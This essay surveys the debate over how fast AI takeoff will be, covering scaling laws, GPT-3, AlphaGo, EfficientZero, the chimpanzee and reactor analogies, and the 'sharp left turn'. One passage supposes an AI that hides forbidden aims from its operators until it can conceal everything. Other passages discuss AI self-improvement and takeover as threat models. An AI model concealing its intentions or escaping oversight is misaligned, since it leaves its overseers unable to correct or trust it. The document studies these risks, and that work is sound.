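# How evidence from scaling changed the dispute over AI takeoff speed

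## The takeoff dispute at the end of 2021

In writing on AI safety, takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence goes from having modest effects on the world to transforming it. Researchers have disagreed since at least 2008 about what that period will look like. Some expect a series of systems, each somewhat better than the last, with the world changing visibly along the way. Others expect AI to matter little for a long time and then, within a short period, to matter more than anything else. This dispute is separate from the question of when advanced AI will arrive, since two people who both expect it in 2040 can disagree about how much AI will have changed the world by 2039.

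### Speed and continuity

The speed of a takeoff is how much clock time it takes. Progress is continuous if each system is only somewhat better than the last on the measure that matters, however quickly the systems follow one another. People often conflate speed and continuity, but CeSIA's *Takeoff*, a chapter of an AI safety textbook, distinguishes them because a takeoff can be fast without any jumps.

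*Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (Astral Codex Ten, 2022) gives an example of continuous progress that would look sudden to most people. Suppose an AI has something like an IQ, which starts at 0.1 and triples every year. In the year it climbs from 5 to 15, its builders publish a paper in a third-tier journal. In the year it climbs from 66 to 200, everything in society changes. Anyone with the right measure could have extrapolated the trend in advance, but everyone else would have seen several years of toys and then one year of upheaval.

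The terms "slow" and "fast" are confusing because they have been defined in different ways. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined them by duration, with a slow takeoff lasting decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. In February 2018, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed a definition based on economic growth instead. Takeoff is slow if world output, the total value of what the world produces, doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles, and fast otherwise. He expected the same pattern at slower growth rates, with an eight-year doubling before a two-year doubling.

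Output that doubles in four years grows by about 19% a year, and output that doubles in one year grows by 100%. The world economy currently doubles roughly every 25 years, which is a little under 3% a year. Christiano was therefore predicting a stage of growth far faster than anything in modern experience, which would end before the explosive stage began. The invented histories below show how the test applies to different cases.

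| Invented history of world output | Yr 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth builds up | 100 | 110 | 130 | 160 | 205 | 280 | 420 | 850 | Slow: doubles over years 0–4, first one-year doubling in years 6–7 |
| Steady boom | 100 | 120 | 144 | 173 | 207 | 249 | 299 | 358 | Slow already: doubles over years 0–4, no one-year doubling yet |
| Sudden jump | 100 | 103 | 106 | 109 | 113 | 116 | 119 | 250 | Fast: the one-year doubling comes first |
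| AI sector quadruples yearly, the rest stands still | 100 | 100 | 100 | 101 | 104 | 116 | 164 | 356 | Fast: the one-year doubling comes first |

The last row shows why the definition needs the word "complete". Output more than triples between year 3 and year 7, but that four-year interval includes the one-year doubling at its end, so it does not count as a warning stage. The row also shows a weakness in the test. The AI sector grows by the same factor every year, yet this world fails the test because the sector is too small to noticeably affect total output until just before it dominates it. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* makes this objection, arguing that AI can develop slowly as a technology and still appear abruptly in the output figures.

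A fast takeoff in this sense would have few precedents. AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020) applied the rule to estimates of world output going back to prehistory and found two periods in which output doubled without first having doubled over a period four times as long. Output doubled between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the beginning of agriculture, with no earlier doubling on record that took 24,000 years or less, though the evidence for this episode is thin. It doubled again in the thousand years after 4000 BC, having never before doubled in four thousand years or less. The Industrial Revolution counts as slow by this rule.

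Christiano's "slow" takeoff is still rapid. He compared it to the Industrial Revolution run 10 to 100 times faster, which would mostly count as moderate on Bostrom's timescale. In his *Arguments about fast takeoff* (2018), weaker AI systems have already transformed the world before the most powerful ones exist, so the effects of AI begin earlier than his opponents expect. Readers kept taking "slow takeoff" to mean that AI is a long way off. *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* (2024) called for "smooth" and "sharp" instead, but the old terms have mostly remained in use.

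### From Hanson to Christiano

The argument began in late 2008 on the blog Overcoming Bias, between the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley. Hanson expected AI to spread as farming and industry had, through many inventions by many people over decades or longer. Yudkowsky expected that AIs able to improve AI would reach superintelligence in a few hours to a few years, depending on when one starts counting, a scenario called "foom". They debated live in June 2011 at the trading firm Jane Street Capital, as Dai and Crowley record in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. In 2013 MIRI collected the exchange as Hanson and Yudkowsky's *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate eBook*, with a technical report by Yudkowsky on the economics of self-improvement. Hanson had assumed that the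 first human-level machines would be uploaded human brains, and his version lost ground as machine learning advanced faster than brain scanning. Christiano took over the gradualist side with his 2018 essay "Takeoff Speeds". On 14 September 2021 Yudkowsky went through that essay line by line in a chatroom. Christiano joined in, and they argued on and off until 27 November, joined for part of that time by the forecaster Ajeya Cotra. MIRI published the logs in late 2021 and early 2022, deliberately leaving them almost unedited.

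Christiano had run the language model alignment team at OpenAI, the company that built GPT-3, and was at the Alignment Research Center when Filan (2021) interviewed him that December for the podcast AXRP. Although he argued for a gradual takeoff, he gave a fast one about a one-in-three chance. His main argument was that a slightly worse version of any powerful AI would come first and would matter almost as much. Yudkowsky's was that general intelligence has a threshold, below which a system with most of the right parts achieves very little.

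### Why safety researchers cared

In 2018 Christiano said the disagreement was about the years before powerful AI exists, which is when safety researchers have to do their work. If takeoff is slow, weaker systems go wrong first and people can study how. CeSIA gives the example of jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting a language model to do what its developers meant it to refuse. Today a developer finds a jailbreak and patches it in the next version. In a fast takeoff the developer might have to prevent every jailbreak in advance, because the system could become too powerful to modify before anyone had a fix.

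The dispute was also about how much warning people would have. Christiano pictured people making the important decisions in a world where "everything is already going crazy", with governments and the public well aware that something big was happening. He thought his opponents pictured a world much like that of 2018, except that someone is about to gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead big enough to overpower all rivals. In that world, most people still believe transformative AI is decades off, and the builders have to rely on whatever alignment theory exists at the time, without trial and error.

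The size of that lead also depends on speed. If a project goes from level with its competitors to far ahead of them in a few weeks, they have no time to copy it. If the same gains take several years, competitors catch up and several groups end up with comparable systems. Neither outcome is plainly safer. In the Astral Codex Ten account, a single developer who happened to be careful could do everything right in a fast takeoff without having to lobby anyone, while a slow takeoff goes through the ordinary muddle of markets and governments, with many chances to influence events and nobody in control of them. The account therefore recommends that the slower the takeoff someone expects, the less they should work on getting every technical detail right in advance, and the more on the capacity to steer governments and companies.

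*How do takeoff speeds affect the probability of bad outcomes* grants that a slow takeoff has the advantage of giving researchers experience with weaker systems, but suggests that when danger grows gradually, they may take each small step without stopping to evaluate it. A single visible threshold, such as switching on a particle collider or setting off the first atomic bomb, gives people an obvious moment to stop and check. The argument rests on few examples, and the post presents it as a guess.

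Speed and continuity also matter for different reasons. Continuity makes the next system predictable from the last, so tests on a weak model provide evidence about a strong one. But even a perfectly smooth takeoff would leave safety researchers almost no chance to use that evidence if it were over in six months.

### Loss, scaling laws and GPT-3

By 2021 both sides were looking at the same evidence, most of it from language models. A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. During pretraining, a computer goes through a huge amount of text and repeatedly adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to raise the probability of the token that actually comes next. People don't have to label the data, because the next token is already in the text.

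Loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. The loss on each token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token, so a probability of 50% gives a loss of 0.69 and a probability of 10% gives 2.30. The model's overall loss is the average over many tokens. A model with a loss of 3 is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens, and a model with a loss of 2 as if it were choosing among about 7.

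Compute is the number of arithmetic operations that training takes, or the hardware that performs them. The usual estimate is six operations per parameter per token of training text. GPT-3, which OpenAI described in May 2020, had 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, so by this estimate its training took about 3 × 10²³ operations.

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to data, that connects these quantities. In its basic form it reads

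$$L(X) = L_\infty + A\,X^{-\alpha}$$

where $X$ is model size, data or compute, $A$ is a constant, $L_\infty$ is a floor that the loss approaches but never goes below, and the exponent $\alpha$ sets how much an increase in $X$ buys. Plotted with logarithmic scales on both axes, the part of the loss above the floor falls along a straight line. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, treats such a law as a local empirical model and not as a universal theorem, since the slope can differ from one experimental setting to another.

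The law that mattered in 2021 came from OpenAI. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion and varied the data, the training time and the shape of the network. Shape hardly mattered. Scale did, and the loss followed simple power laws with no floor term:

$$L(N) = (N_c/N)^{0.076}, \qquad L(D) = (D_c/D)^{0.095}, \qquad L(C) = (C_c/C)^{0.050}$$

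for parameters $N$, tokens $D$ and well-spent compute $C$, where $N_c$, $D_c$ and $C_c$ are fitted constants. The exponents are small, so progress is expensive. Doubling the parameters cuts the loss by about 5%, and ten times the compute cuts it by about 11%. To halve the loss through compute alone, one would need 2²⁰ times as much, roughly a million times. But a laboratory could work out the price before paying it, and that was new.

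GPT-3 tested the scaling law over a further hundredfold increase in compute. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) trained eight models, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, and the loss stayed very close to the earlier trend. They followed Kaplan and colleagues' advice to use most of any increase in compute for larger models and comparatively little for more text. DeepMind's Chinchilla work overturned that advice in 2022.

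Kaplan and colleagues knew the line could not go on forever, because human text is partly unpredictable and no model can reach zero loss. Their formulas for compute and data also contradicted each other at around a trillion parameters, give or take a factor of ten, so the law had to fail at or before that point. They had no theory of why the law held.

GPT-3 attracted attention mostly for what it could do. Researchers had usually adapted a pretrained model to each new task by training it further on thousands of labelled examples. With GPT-3, they could put a few dozen worked examples, or only an instruction, in the prompt without changing its parameters. Given examples, it answered 71% of the questions in the trivia test TriviaQA correctly, a record for models that could not look anything up. It correctly supplied the last word of a passage 86% of the time, compared with 68% for the previous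 best system. It still did poorly on some reading comprehension tests and at judging whether one sentence follows from another.

None of this settled the argument about takeoff, because the law predicts loss, which does not directly measure ability. Kaplan and colleagues, who thanked Christiano and Cotra among others for discussions and comments on drafts, raised the problem themselves. They wrote that a smooth fall in loss might hide abrupt changes in what a model can do, much as smooth economic growth does not show which inventions produced it. The same curve was therefore compatible with both Christiano's and Yudkowsky's views. In MIRI's summary of the conversations, Christiano held that GPT-3 was already essentially the technology of general AI and needed only decades of steady scaling, while Yudkowsky held that nobody yet knew how to build general AI.

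## The case for continuous progress

Christiano bases his case on how many researchers are already working on a technology, how much they spend, and what that leaves for a newcomer to find. The case does not depend on the loss curve being smooth.

In a 2018 essay, which Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) quote at length in their first chat log, Christiano argued from investors' incentives that a slightly worse AI comes before any very powerful one. Suppose a project can raise enough money to train an AI that could take over the world. Six months earlier, somebody could almost certainly have raised half as much, trained an AI that could transform the world but not take it over, and made enormous profits in the meantime. A rival could likewise have bought much of the military advantage sooner and for less money. A jump from modest to overwhelming power therefore requires both a clever inventor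 and a failure by everyone else to pursue these smaller gains.

### Why jumps are rarer in crowded fields

By November 2021, Christiano had reduced the case for continuous progress to two generalizations, which he gave in Christiano and Yudkowsky, the final log of their exchange. The first is that when many people work on something and make slow, steady progress, giant jumps are surprising and account for little of the total. The second is that many people generally work on something if it is worth a lot of money. He thought both were typically true, with exceptions.

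A young field is full of improvements nobody has tried, and whoever finds a large one gets far ahead. As more people join the field, they find the large, easy improvements first, and later progress comes from many teams each adding a little. The sum of hundreds of these additions is predictable, even though each one is not. Christiano told Filan that an overlooked idea worth as much as a tenfold bigger computer is an exceptional find, and that such finds become very hard to make once a field matures. He conceded that they are more likely in machine learning than in aircraft design.

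Carl Shulman, a researcher who joined Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky for their conversation of 22–24 September, restated this point in terms of probability. He argued that AI that speeds up AI research already produces wild acceleration near the end, and that also expecting a record-breaking algorithm to appear at the same moment adds a second unlikely event to the first.

Christiano guessed in 2021 that the world spent about $10 billion a year on AI research and $100 billion on hardware research. He expected spending to reach trillions by the time AI was automating its own development. He said he would move towards Yudkowsky's view if research spending jumped from $100 billion to $1 trillion in a single year. A field that grew that fast would not have had time to exhaust its easy gains.

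Yudkowsky doubted that people crowd into valuable things so reliably. In Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky's log of 20–21 September, he gave the example of Evergrande, a Chinese property developer in financial trouble. He had read about its problems several weeks before they caused a sharp dip in the markets. Financial markets have far more participants than AI and far lower barriers to entry, so if even they react late and abruptly, he saw no reason to expect wise investors to smooth out the arrival of AI. Christiano replied that the market had fallen 1.5% over a long weekend, after drifting down 2.5% in the previous two weeks.

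The sudden price moves are weak evidence, since anyone could make an easy profit by selling early if the price fell smoothly and predictably. The market's late reaction is better evidence, because if investors can overlook a published story for weeks, they can overlook a line of research for years. In Yudkowsky's reading, Christiano had to rule out that anyone could spend $1 billion on the key path to general AI before anyone else had spent $100 million on it. Yudkowsky thought the history of invention was full of such neglected paths.

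### Innovation and industry

Yudkowsky said one question was whether general AI is more like an innovation or like a performance measure over an entire large industry, and Christiano agreed that this was the difference between them. The argument for continuous progress is that an innovation can improve by leaps because hardly anyone has worked on it, but for the same reason its first version is poor and matters little. Making it matter takes money, staff and years, and by then it has become an industry, in which progress comes in small steps. On this account, a technology makes its biggest leaps before it has its biggest effects.

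Yudkowsky used the Wright brothers' aeroplane as an example of abrupt progress, since earlier machines did not fly and this one did. Cotra replied that the first flight changed little about travel. The cost of a passenger mile fell gradually as many engineers later worked to lower it, whereas almost nobody before 1903 had been trying to increase the height flown. In her summary of Christiano's view, AI has already had its equivalent of the first flight, something like AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network that set off the boom in deep learning. On this view, the work since then corresponds to the decades of building better aircraft.

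Christiano asked for a technology other than nuclear weapons that had made the kind of jump Yudkowsky expected, and he treated the bomb as the largest jump that was plausible. The Manhattan Project took years and tens of billions of dollars, in a country that accounted for about 35% of the world's munitions spending. Even then, he thought, a few more years and a few tens of billions of dollars would have produced a significant but not absurd improvement in destruction per dollar. Yudkowsky replied that someone can always find a graph on which the past looks like business as usual.

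Rob Bensinger of MIRI objected to the whole method, arguing that whether a compact algorithm for scientific reasoning exists is a fact about computer science, on which the history of bridges and steamships has little bearing. Cotra answered that the historical surveys address the narrower question of how often someone finds a trick that beats the rest by a wide margin when people put a lot of effort into improving something. That makes the history relevant, but only if people are putting their effort into the thing that turns out to matter.

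Christiano had some evidence from AI itself. The transformer, the network design behind GPT-3, is the best-known innovation in language modelling. He read a graph in Kaplan and colleagues' scaling paper as showing that the older design that the transformer replaced was behind by only about a factor of three once researchers kept improving it. He considered that gap small compared with the gains from building bigger models.

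### Ten years ahead of trend in Go

AI had nonetheless made some obvious leaps, and the largest was in the board game Go. AlphaGo, a program from the Google-owned laboratory DeepMind, beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Its successor AlphaZero learned by playing against itself and became far stronger still. (Christiano's figures come from the version called AlphaGo Zero.)

Go programs improved by about one stone a year from 1980 until AlphaGo. A stone is roughly the gap between one amateur rank and the next. Christiano first estimated that AlphaZero was 7 to 10 stones above that trend, attributed about 3 of them to extra computing power, and called the result five or six years ahead of schedule. Yudkowsky was suspicious of measuring progress in stones. He said somebody could have searched for a measure that made the past look orderly, and that the obvious measure was Elo, a rating that translates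 differences in strength into chances of winning.

Christiano recalculated how far AlphaZero was ahead of the earlier trend in Go. DeepMind's figures put it about 3,200 Elo points above the best system of 2012, and the old trend was about 200 points a year, so Go programs had made 16 years of progress in five, which put them 11 years ahead. Faster hardware accounted for at least two of those years, and self-play tends to exaggerate differences at the top of the scale, so he lowered his estimate to between seven and nine years. In a later note he settled on probably ten, and agreed that this was a lot more than five.

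Paul Christiano did not think AlphaGo's leap damaged his argument, because few people had been working on Go programs. Lone programmers had set the records until a large laboratory devoted more engineers and computers to the game than anyone had before, and he thought a leap was to be expected in such cases. Yudkowsky replied that companies were already spending billions on better software in 2015, yet no other team of 15 people with a corporation's chips was building anything like AlphaGo. He argued that a similar gap could exist even with a trillion dollars going into AI research.

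The leap had not looked predictable at the time either. Yudkowsky recalled that skilled forecasters gave AlphaGo a 20% chance of beating Lee Sedol, and that he had not disagreed with them. Christiano thought an earlier research paper had made the result easy to predict. Yudkowsky said he would be impressed if someone had recorded that prediction before the match.

### A fourfold gain at Atari

On 3 November Yudkowsky gave a new example, which he said would falsify Christiano's view outright if the reports were true. A program called EfficientZero had learned to play Atari video games from 100,000 frames, or about two hours of play. MuZero, the DeepMind program it built on, had used 200 million frames.

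The ratio of 2,000 was misleading, because MuZero had gone on to reach higher scores. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher at DeepMind, pointed out that the paper's headline result was a score 2.7 to 2.8 times the previous best, which he did not find crazy. Yudkowsky answered that a ratio of scores means little, and that it was more useful to ask how many frames the older method would need to catch up. The independent writer Gwern estimated that it would need about four times as many, basing the estimate on the version of MuZero that makes better use of each frame.

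Christiano suspected the true figure was somewhat higher, but a fourfold gain fitted the trend. He guessed that MuZero had been a twofold improvement on the method of a year earlier, which had been perhaps a fourfold improvement on the one before that.

Christiano also argued that few people had worked on the 100,000-frame test, and only for about two years. MuZero was not designed for it, and a small academic group held the record with a method called SPR. SPR learned to predict the game in rich detail, while MuZero searched ahead through possible moves. EfficientZero did both, and he thought academics had not already combined them mainly because MuZero's search is hard to rebuild.

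Richard Ngo, another AI researcher in the conversation, objected that DeepMind regarded both Atari and learning from little data as steps towards general AI. If it had neglected the problem, that counted against a theory in which people aiming at general AI keep progress smooth. Christiano replied that learning these games absurdly fast was one of the less interesting Atari problems. He said that if DeepMind had made a comparable effort in 2020 and failed, he would have given a new project of that size only a 10–20% chance of big progress.

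Later evidence supported Christiano. DeepMind published a very similar method within days, and one of its employees said the laboratory had tried and dropped the main trick earlier, before it cared about data efficiency. On 5 November Yudkowsky accepted that a fourfold gain over two years was the normal speed of software improvement, and three weeks later he granted Christiano "a Bayes point", meaning a small piece of evidence in his favour.

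He added that if progress is small in most weeks but jumps once every year or two, Christiano's predictions will do slightly better in many cases and then much worse in one, so only a long run of cases can separate the two views. The size of this gain also remained an estimate, since the paper's first author told Yudkowsky that the team had not measured it.

### The load-bearing assumption

The dispute over Atari led Yudkowsky to ask whether Christiano's argument depended on assuming that world-changing AI would come from mainstream research, and not from an unusual line of research that other methods had been outperforming a few months earlier. Christiano said that something like this was "definitely a load-bearing assumption".

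He ranked fields from least to most crowded: work like EfficientZero, the language modelling of 2016, the computer vision of 2014, and the language modelling and computer vision of 2021. He expected any field close to transformative AI to be far more crowded than these. He estimated that work like EfficientZero was at least a thousand times more neglected than such a field would be, and that even the language modelling of 2021 was a thousand to ten thousand times smaller than the semiconductor industry. If the winning method had the potential to succeed suddenly, he expected speculators to have already invested heavily in it, even if it was not the most profitable method available.

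A big application of AI that came from a clever insight in an uncrowded field would seriously challenge his view. If the Atari result had turned out to be the missing ingredient for useful robots, for example, he would have been "actually for real surprised". He similarly told Filan in December that periodic big wins by small groups would make him more sympathetic to foom, and that he expected progress to become more boring as the field grew.

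This is a real test, but a loose one. Christiano exempted AlphaZero and EfficientZero because he judged that their fields had too little investment to count, and he made both judgements after the results were in. Yudkowsky complained that whenever he named an event, he was told that the present was too unlike the future in question. He also pointed out that the same excuse would rule out most of the smooth benchmark trends cited for Christiano's view, which also came from fields with little money in them. Christiano responded by offering bets on almost any quantity in AI, and the two eventually settled on one about the International Mathematical Olympiad.

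### A time to foom that keeps shrinking

Christiano also expected continuous progress in AI's ability to foom without human help. He suggested measuring this by how long a given AI would take to foom on its own. Early systems might take centuries, so nobody would try it. The time would fall as hardware and software improved, and his natural guess was that it would halve each year.

Both men agreed that an AI able to foom in two years would come before one able to do it in two hours, but they disagreed about whether it would come more than two years earlier. If it does, the slower system finishes its foom before the faster one exists, and the two-hour foom never happens. In the invented example below, the time needed to foom starts at eight years. In one version it halves every year, and in the other an AI below a certain threshold cannot foom at all.

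| Year in which the AI starts | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to foom, halving yearly | 8 years | 4 years | 2 years | 1 year | 6 months | 3 months |
| Finishes in year | 8 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 4.5 | 5.25 |
| Time to foom, with a threshold in year 5 | never | never | never | never | never | 3 months |
| Finishes in year | – | – | – | – | – | 5.25 |

If the time an AI needs to take off halves steadily, the first AIs to finish will be those that take one or two years, but if there is a threshold, the first takeoff anyone sees will last three months. Cotra summarized the disagreement this way: Yudkowsky expected the time to drop from infinity to a fairly small number, while Christiano expected it to drop to a large number and keep falling. Yudkowsky did not believe that GPT-3 would foom even if it had a billion times longer to think. Christiano agreed about GPT-3, but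 thought the minimum level of ability was probably not hard to reach. Yudkowsky's first reason for expecting a threshold is the gap between chimpanzees and humans.

In practice, Christiano expected people and AIs to work together and make faster progress than AIs alone. AI would become the main source of progress once its contribution matched that of humans, when the field would be moving only about twice as fast as before. If human researchers had been doubling AI's output every year, the next doubling would take about six months and the one after that three. If the intervals kept halving, they would add up to one year, so even this gradual handover would end in an explosion unless something slowed it. Christiano thought this scenario, in which AIs completely replace researchers before having any physical effect on the economy, was coherent but rather unlikely.

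He told Filan that his best guess was one to five years between AI that doubles human productivity and AI that makes human labour essentially obsolete. He thought Yudkowsky might say a month. He called his own scenario "still pretty scary" and was not sure it left him any less afraid than a foom in one laboratory would. The company at the centre might be running a $500 billion project with the whole world watching, but most AI safety work would also have to happen inside that project in those few years, and AIs would do much of it.

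## The case for a sharp threshold

Yudkowsky accepted that a slightly worse version of any powerful AI would come first, but he rejected Christiano's inference that this version would matter almost as much. In the comments that open the log of their discussion, he objected that an AI with 19 of the 20 necessary insights need not have 95% of the later system's intelligence, and that a precursor with 95% of the technology need not have even 10% of the impact.

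His examples from business are weak. He knew of no company that had 95% of Jeff Bezos's ideas and ended up with a tenth of Amazon's value, and no forerunner of Bitcoin that handled a tenth of its transactions. But shops and currencies attract users partly because they already have users, so a rival can fail even if its technology works just as well. DeepMind's protein program AlphaFold is a better example. Its second version was accurate enough to start replacing other ways of finding a protein's shape, which the first was not.

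A small gain in ability can also change an AI's behaviour. Suppose an AI wants something its operators would forbid. If it can hide only 95% of what it is doing, they would catch it if it acted, so its best plan is to do nothing suspicious until it can hide everything. The operators see a well-behaved system until then, even if its skill at concealment has grown smoothly.

Yudkowsky expected world output to stay on trend for a similar reason. He thought regulation and slow adoption, not a shortage of cleverness, held the economy back. Researchers in 2021 could design a vaccine in a day but then had to wait for permission to sell it, so an AI that designed one in an hour would change little. A company might build a true self-driving car years before any government allowed it on the road. But an AI that could build its own molecular factories could operate without regulatory approval. He therefore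 expected growth to continue at around 5% a year until everybody died, with no period of 30% growth first.

Christiano found it improbable that the whole world would refuse to build more factories, robots and solar panels. Yudkowsky agreed that 10% growth in one year, clearly caused by AI, would look like the beginning of Christiano's scenario, although such growth was also possible under his own model. He had no comparable early sign for his view. Output would stay on trend before a sudden takeoff, but also if no takeoff were coming.

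### Humans and chimpanzees

Yudkowsky's main example is the human species. He estimated that chimpanzees have at least 95% of the human brain's machinery, yet they have far less than 10% of the human effect on the world. Natural selection shaped human brains for chipping handaxes and outwitting other humans, but the same brains can also build nuclear plants. Evolution works by adding a fairly small number of genes, so a small change to a chimpanzee-like design must have opened up a huge number of new abilities at once. He concluded that at least some small changes to a mind have very large effects, and that AI researchers could come across one.

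He returned to the comparison in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his 2025 book with Nate Soares, the president of MIRI. In *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, part of the book's online companion, they point out that human brains have the same main parts as chimpanzee brains but are three or four times larger. Our ancestors' brains grew gradually, yet their abilities pulled ahead of chimpanzees' quickly by evolutionary standards. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* adds that the number of neurons also roughly quadrupled between rhesus monkeys and chimpanzees, without a comparable jump in ability. On this view, most increases in scale make an animal somewhat more capable, but one of them produces a species that takes over the planet.

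Christiano had answered this in his 2018 essay, arguing that evolution selected chimpanzees for reproducing as chimpanzees, which barely depended on technology, science or the ability to build up a culture. Simple changes that would have made them far better at technology could therefore go unused for millions of years. AI developers are trying to make their systems useful, so they will adopt simple improvements as soon as they find them, and usefulness will grow steadily. On this account, the human case shows how fast a trait can change when nothing has been selecting for it. Neglected features of ordinary technologies can change quickly for the same reason.

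Yudkowsky granted that the curve should look somewhat different when people are aiming for generality, and that GPT-3 already had a broad but shallow kind that no animal has. But he called the rest of Christiano's reply an argument from ignorance, because Christiano gave a reason why AI might not repeat the human pattern and then assumed that the alternative would be smooth. Christiano needed AI to become general enough to double the world economy in four years without anyone finding the more powerful kind of generality during those years. Yudkowsky saw no reason to treat that as the default.

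In *Continuing the takeoffs debate* (2020), Richard Ngo separated two claims in Christiano's reply. He assigned a 50% probability to the claim that human progress would have been much less abrupt if evolution had been selecting for culture all along, and 30% to the claim that people will continually pursue every simple but powerful change to their AIs. If the claims are independent, the probability that both hold is 15%. But Ngo moved only slightly towards expecting a fast takeoff, because he was unsure that he had found the right questions.

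One of his reasons for doubt was that culture itself might have a threshold. If each learner copies a skill correctly with probability *p*, the skill passes through 1/(1 − *p*) people on average before someone copies it wrong. Raising *p* from 90% to 95% lengthens the chain from 10 people to 20, and raising it to 99% lengthens it to 100. Culture would then become valuable quite abruptly for a species whose memory and social skills improve steadily, whatever evolution was selecting for. A commenter replied that this applies to one skill at a time, and that easy skills would reach the threshold long before hard ones.

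Rohin Shah objected to Ngo's second claim. He wrote that Christiano's argument only requires people to judge AIs by how useful they are, not to be thorough or clever, and that evolution never selected chimpanzees for usefulness. This seems right as a reading of Christiano, but it leaves open whether people can see a large improvement coming before they have built it.

The human case also does not show that the missing ingredient was a new idea. In Christiano and colleagues' log, Shulman saw little evidence in the history of human brains for a fundamental software innovation, as opposed to more hardware and gradual selection for thinking and culture. He considered the record of AI better evidence. AI systems had taken decades to pass through the human range in many fields, and they were learning mathematics and language with far less computing power than a brain has. Cotra added that if the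 difference between chimpanzees and humans was mostly size, Yudkowsky should be more open to general AI arriving through steady work on existing methods. Yudkowsky replied that the Wright brothers had not needed a new kind of steel either.

### The reactor example

Christiano had written that an AI that is mediocre at self-improvement would come before one that is great at it. Yudkowsky answered with an example from nuclear physics. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons, which can split further atoms. The neutron multiplication factor *k* is the average number of neutrons in one generation for each neutron in the generation before. A pile of uranium that starts with $N_0$ neutrons has

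$$N_n = N_0\,k^n$$

after *n* generations. He contrasted a factor of 0.999 with one of 1.001. Here each pile starts with 1,000 neutrons.

| Generations | 100 | 300 | 700 | 3,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *k* = 0.999 | 905 | 741 | 496 | 50 | fewer than 1 |
| *k* = 1.001 | 1,105 | 1,350 | 2,013 | about 20,000 | about 22 million |

After 300 generations, the second pile has less than twice as many neutrons as the first. After 10,000, the first has died out and the second has grown 22,000-fold, and the formula sets no limit on further growth. A 0.2% difference in design causes these opposite outcomes, but it takes many generations to become noticeable.

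Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) took the example from the first reactor, which the physicist Enrico Fermi started in Chicago on 2 December 1942. Its multiplication factor was about 1.0006. Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the official history of the bomb project, gives the same figure. The neutron count doubled every two minutes for 28 minutes, a 16,000-fold increase. It rose that slowly only because about 0.6% of the neutrons came out late, from the decay of fission products. If the neutrons released immediately had been enough to give a factor of 1.0006, the count would have doubled every tenth of a second. At that speed, all 10,000 generations in the table would take about one second.

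In *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, also from the book's companion, Yudkowsky and Soares put the margin between a working reactor and a runaway one at 0.65%. Fermi stayed within it because he had worked out the physics beforehand. They argue that nobody understands AI well enough to make a similar calculation for it.

For an AI, *k* would be the amount of further improvement each improvement makes possible. If *k* is below 1, each round of self-improvement yields less than the last and the process dies out. If *k* is slightly above 1, the result may resemble ordinary economic growth speeding up. Yudkowsky expected an explosion if an AI could reinvest its gains immediately, by rewriting its software or taking over existing computers, without waiting for new chip factories. Later models of automated research express a similar condition as *r* greater than 1.

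He again used human evolution as evidence that the returns would be large enough. The step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so gains in intelligence had not become exponentially harder to find. People have also never been able to use the gains from science to enlarge their own brains or speed up their neurons, as an AI could. The reactor shows that a smooth cause can have an abrupt effect, but he added in a footnote that it was not an argument by analogy. An estimate of *k* for AI has to come from evidence about AI.

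Christiano can use the same mathematics to reply. Uranium emits some neutrons spontaneously, so the neutron level in a pile below the threshold settles at 1/(1 − *k*) times what those neutrons alone would produce, which is 10 times at *k* = 0.9 and 1,000 times at *k* = 0.999. This is why the count in Chicago rose and levelled off each time Fermi's team pulled the control rod out a little further. If human researchers are the steady source and AI multiplies their work, AI research would run at twice its old speed when *k* reaches 0.5 and ten times when it reaches 0.9, so people would see it accelerating before it could sustain itself.

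How much warning this gives depends on how quickly *k* rises. Yudkowsky guessed that an AI mediocre at self-improvement would come a month before a great one, or possibly an hour. He based this on humans, who took roughly 10,000 years to go from being mediocre at improving their mental tools to being barely able to build AI, an instant by evolutionary standards. That reasoning compares cultural change with genetic evolution. The difference in speed between AI systems and the researchers who improve them is much smaller, at least at the start.

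### The sharp left turn

Soares connected the threshold to alignment, the problem of getting an AI to pursue what its developers intend. His essay on the "sharp left turn", which MIRI published in July 2022, describes an AI whose abilities suddenly start to work far outside its training but whose good behaviour does not carry over in the same way. The AI masters physics, bioengineering and psychology without practising its most dangerous feats, much as humans reached the Moon without having evolved to build rockets.

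The argument depends on a difference between beliefs and goals. An AI with a false belief makes failed predictions and can correct itself, so many starting points lead to the same general competence, but nothing in the world corrects a wrong goal in this way. Soares's example was again human evolution, which selected our ancestors for leaving descendants and gave them a taste for sex and rich food. When humans became clever enough to understand reproduction, they invented contraception instead of adopting reproduction as their purpose. Safety methods that worked on every earlier system could therefore fail when abilities jump.

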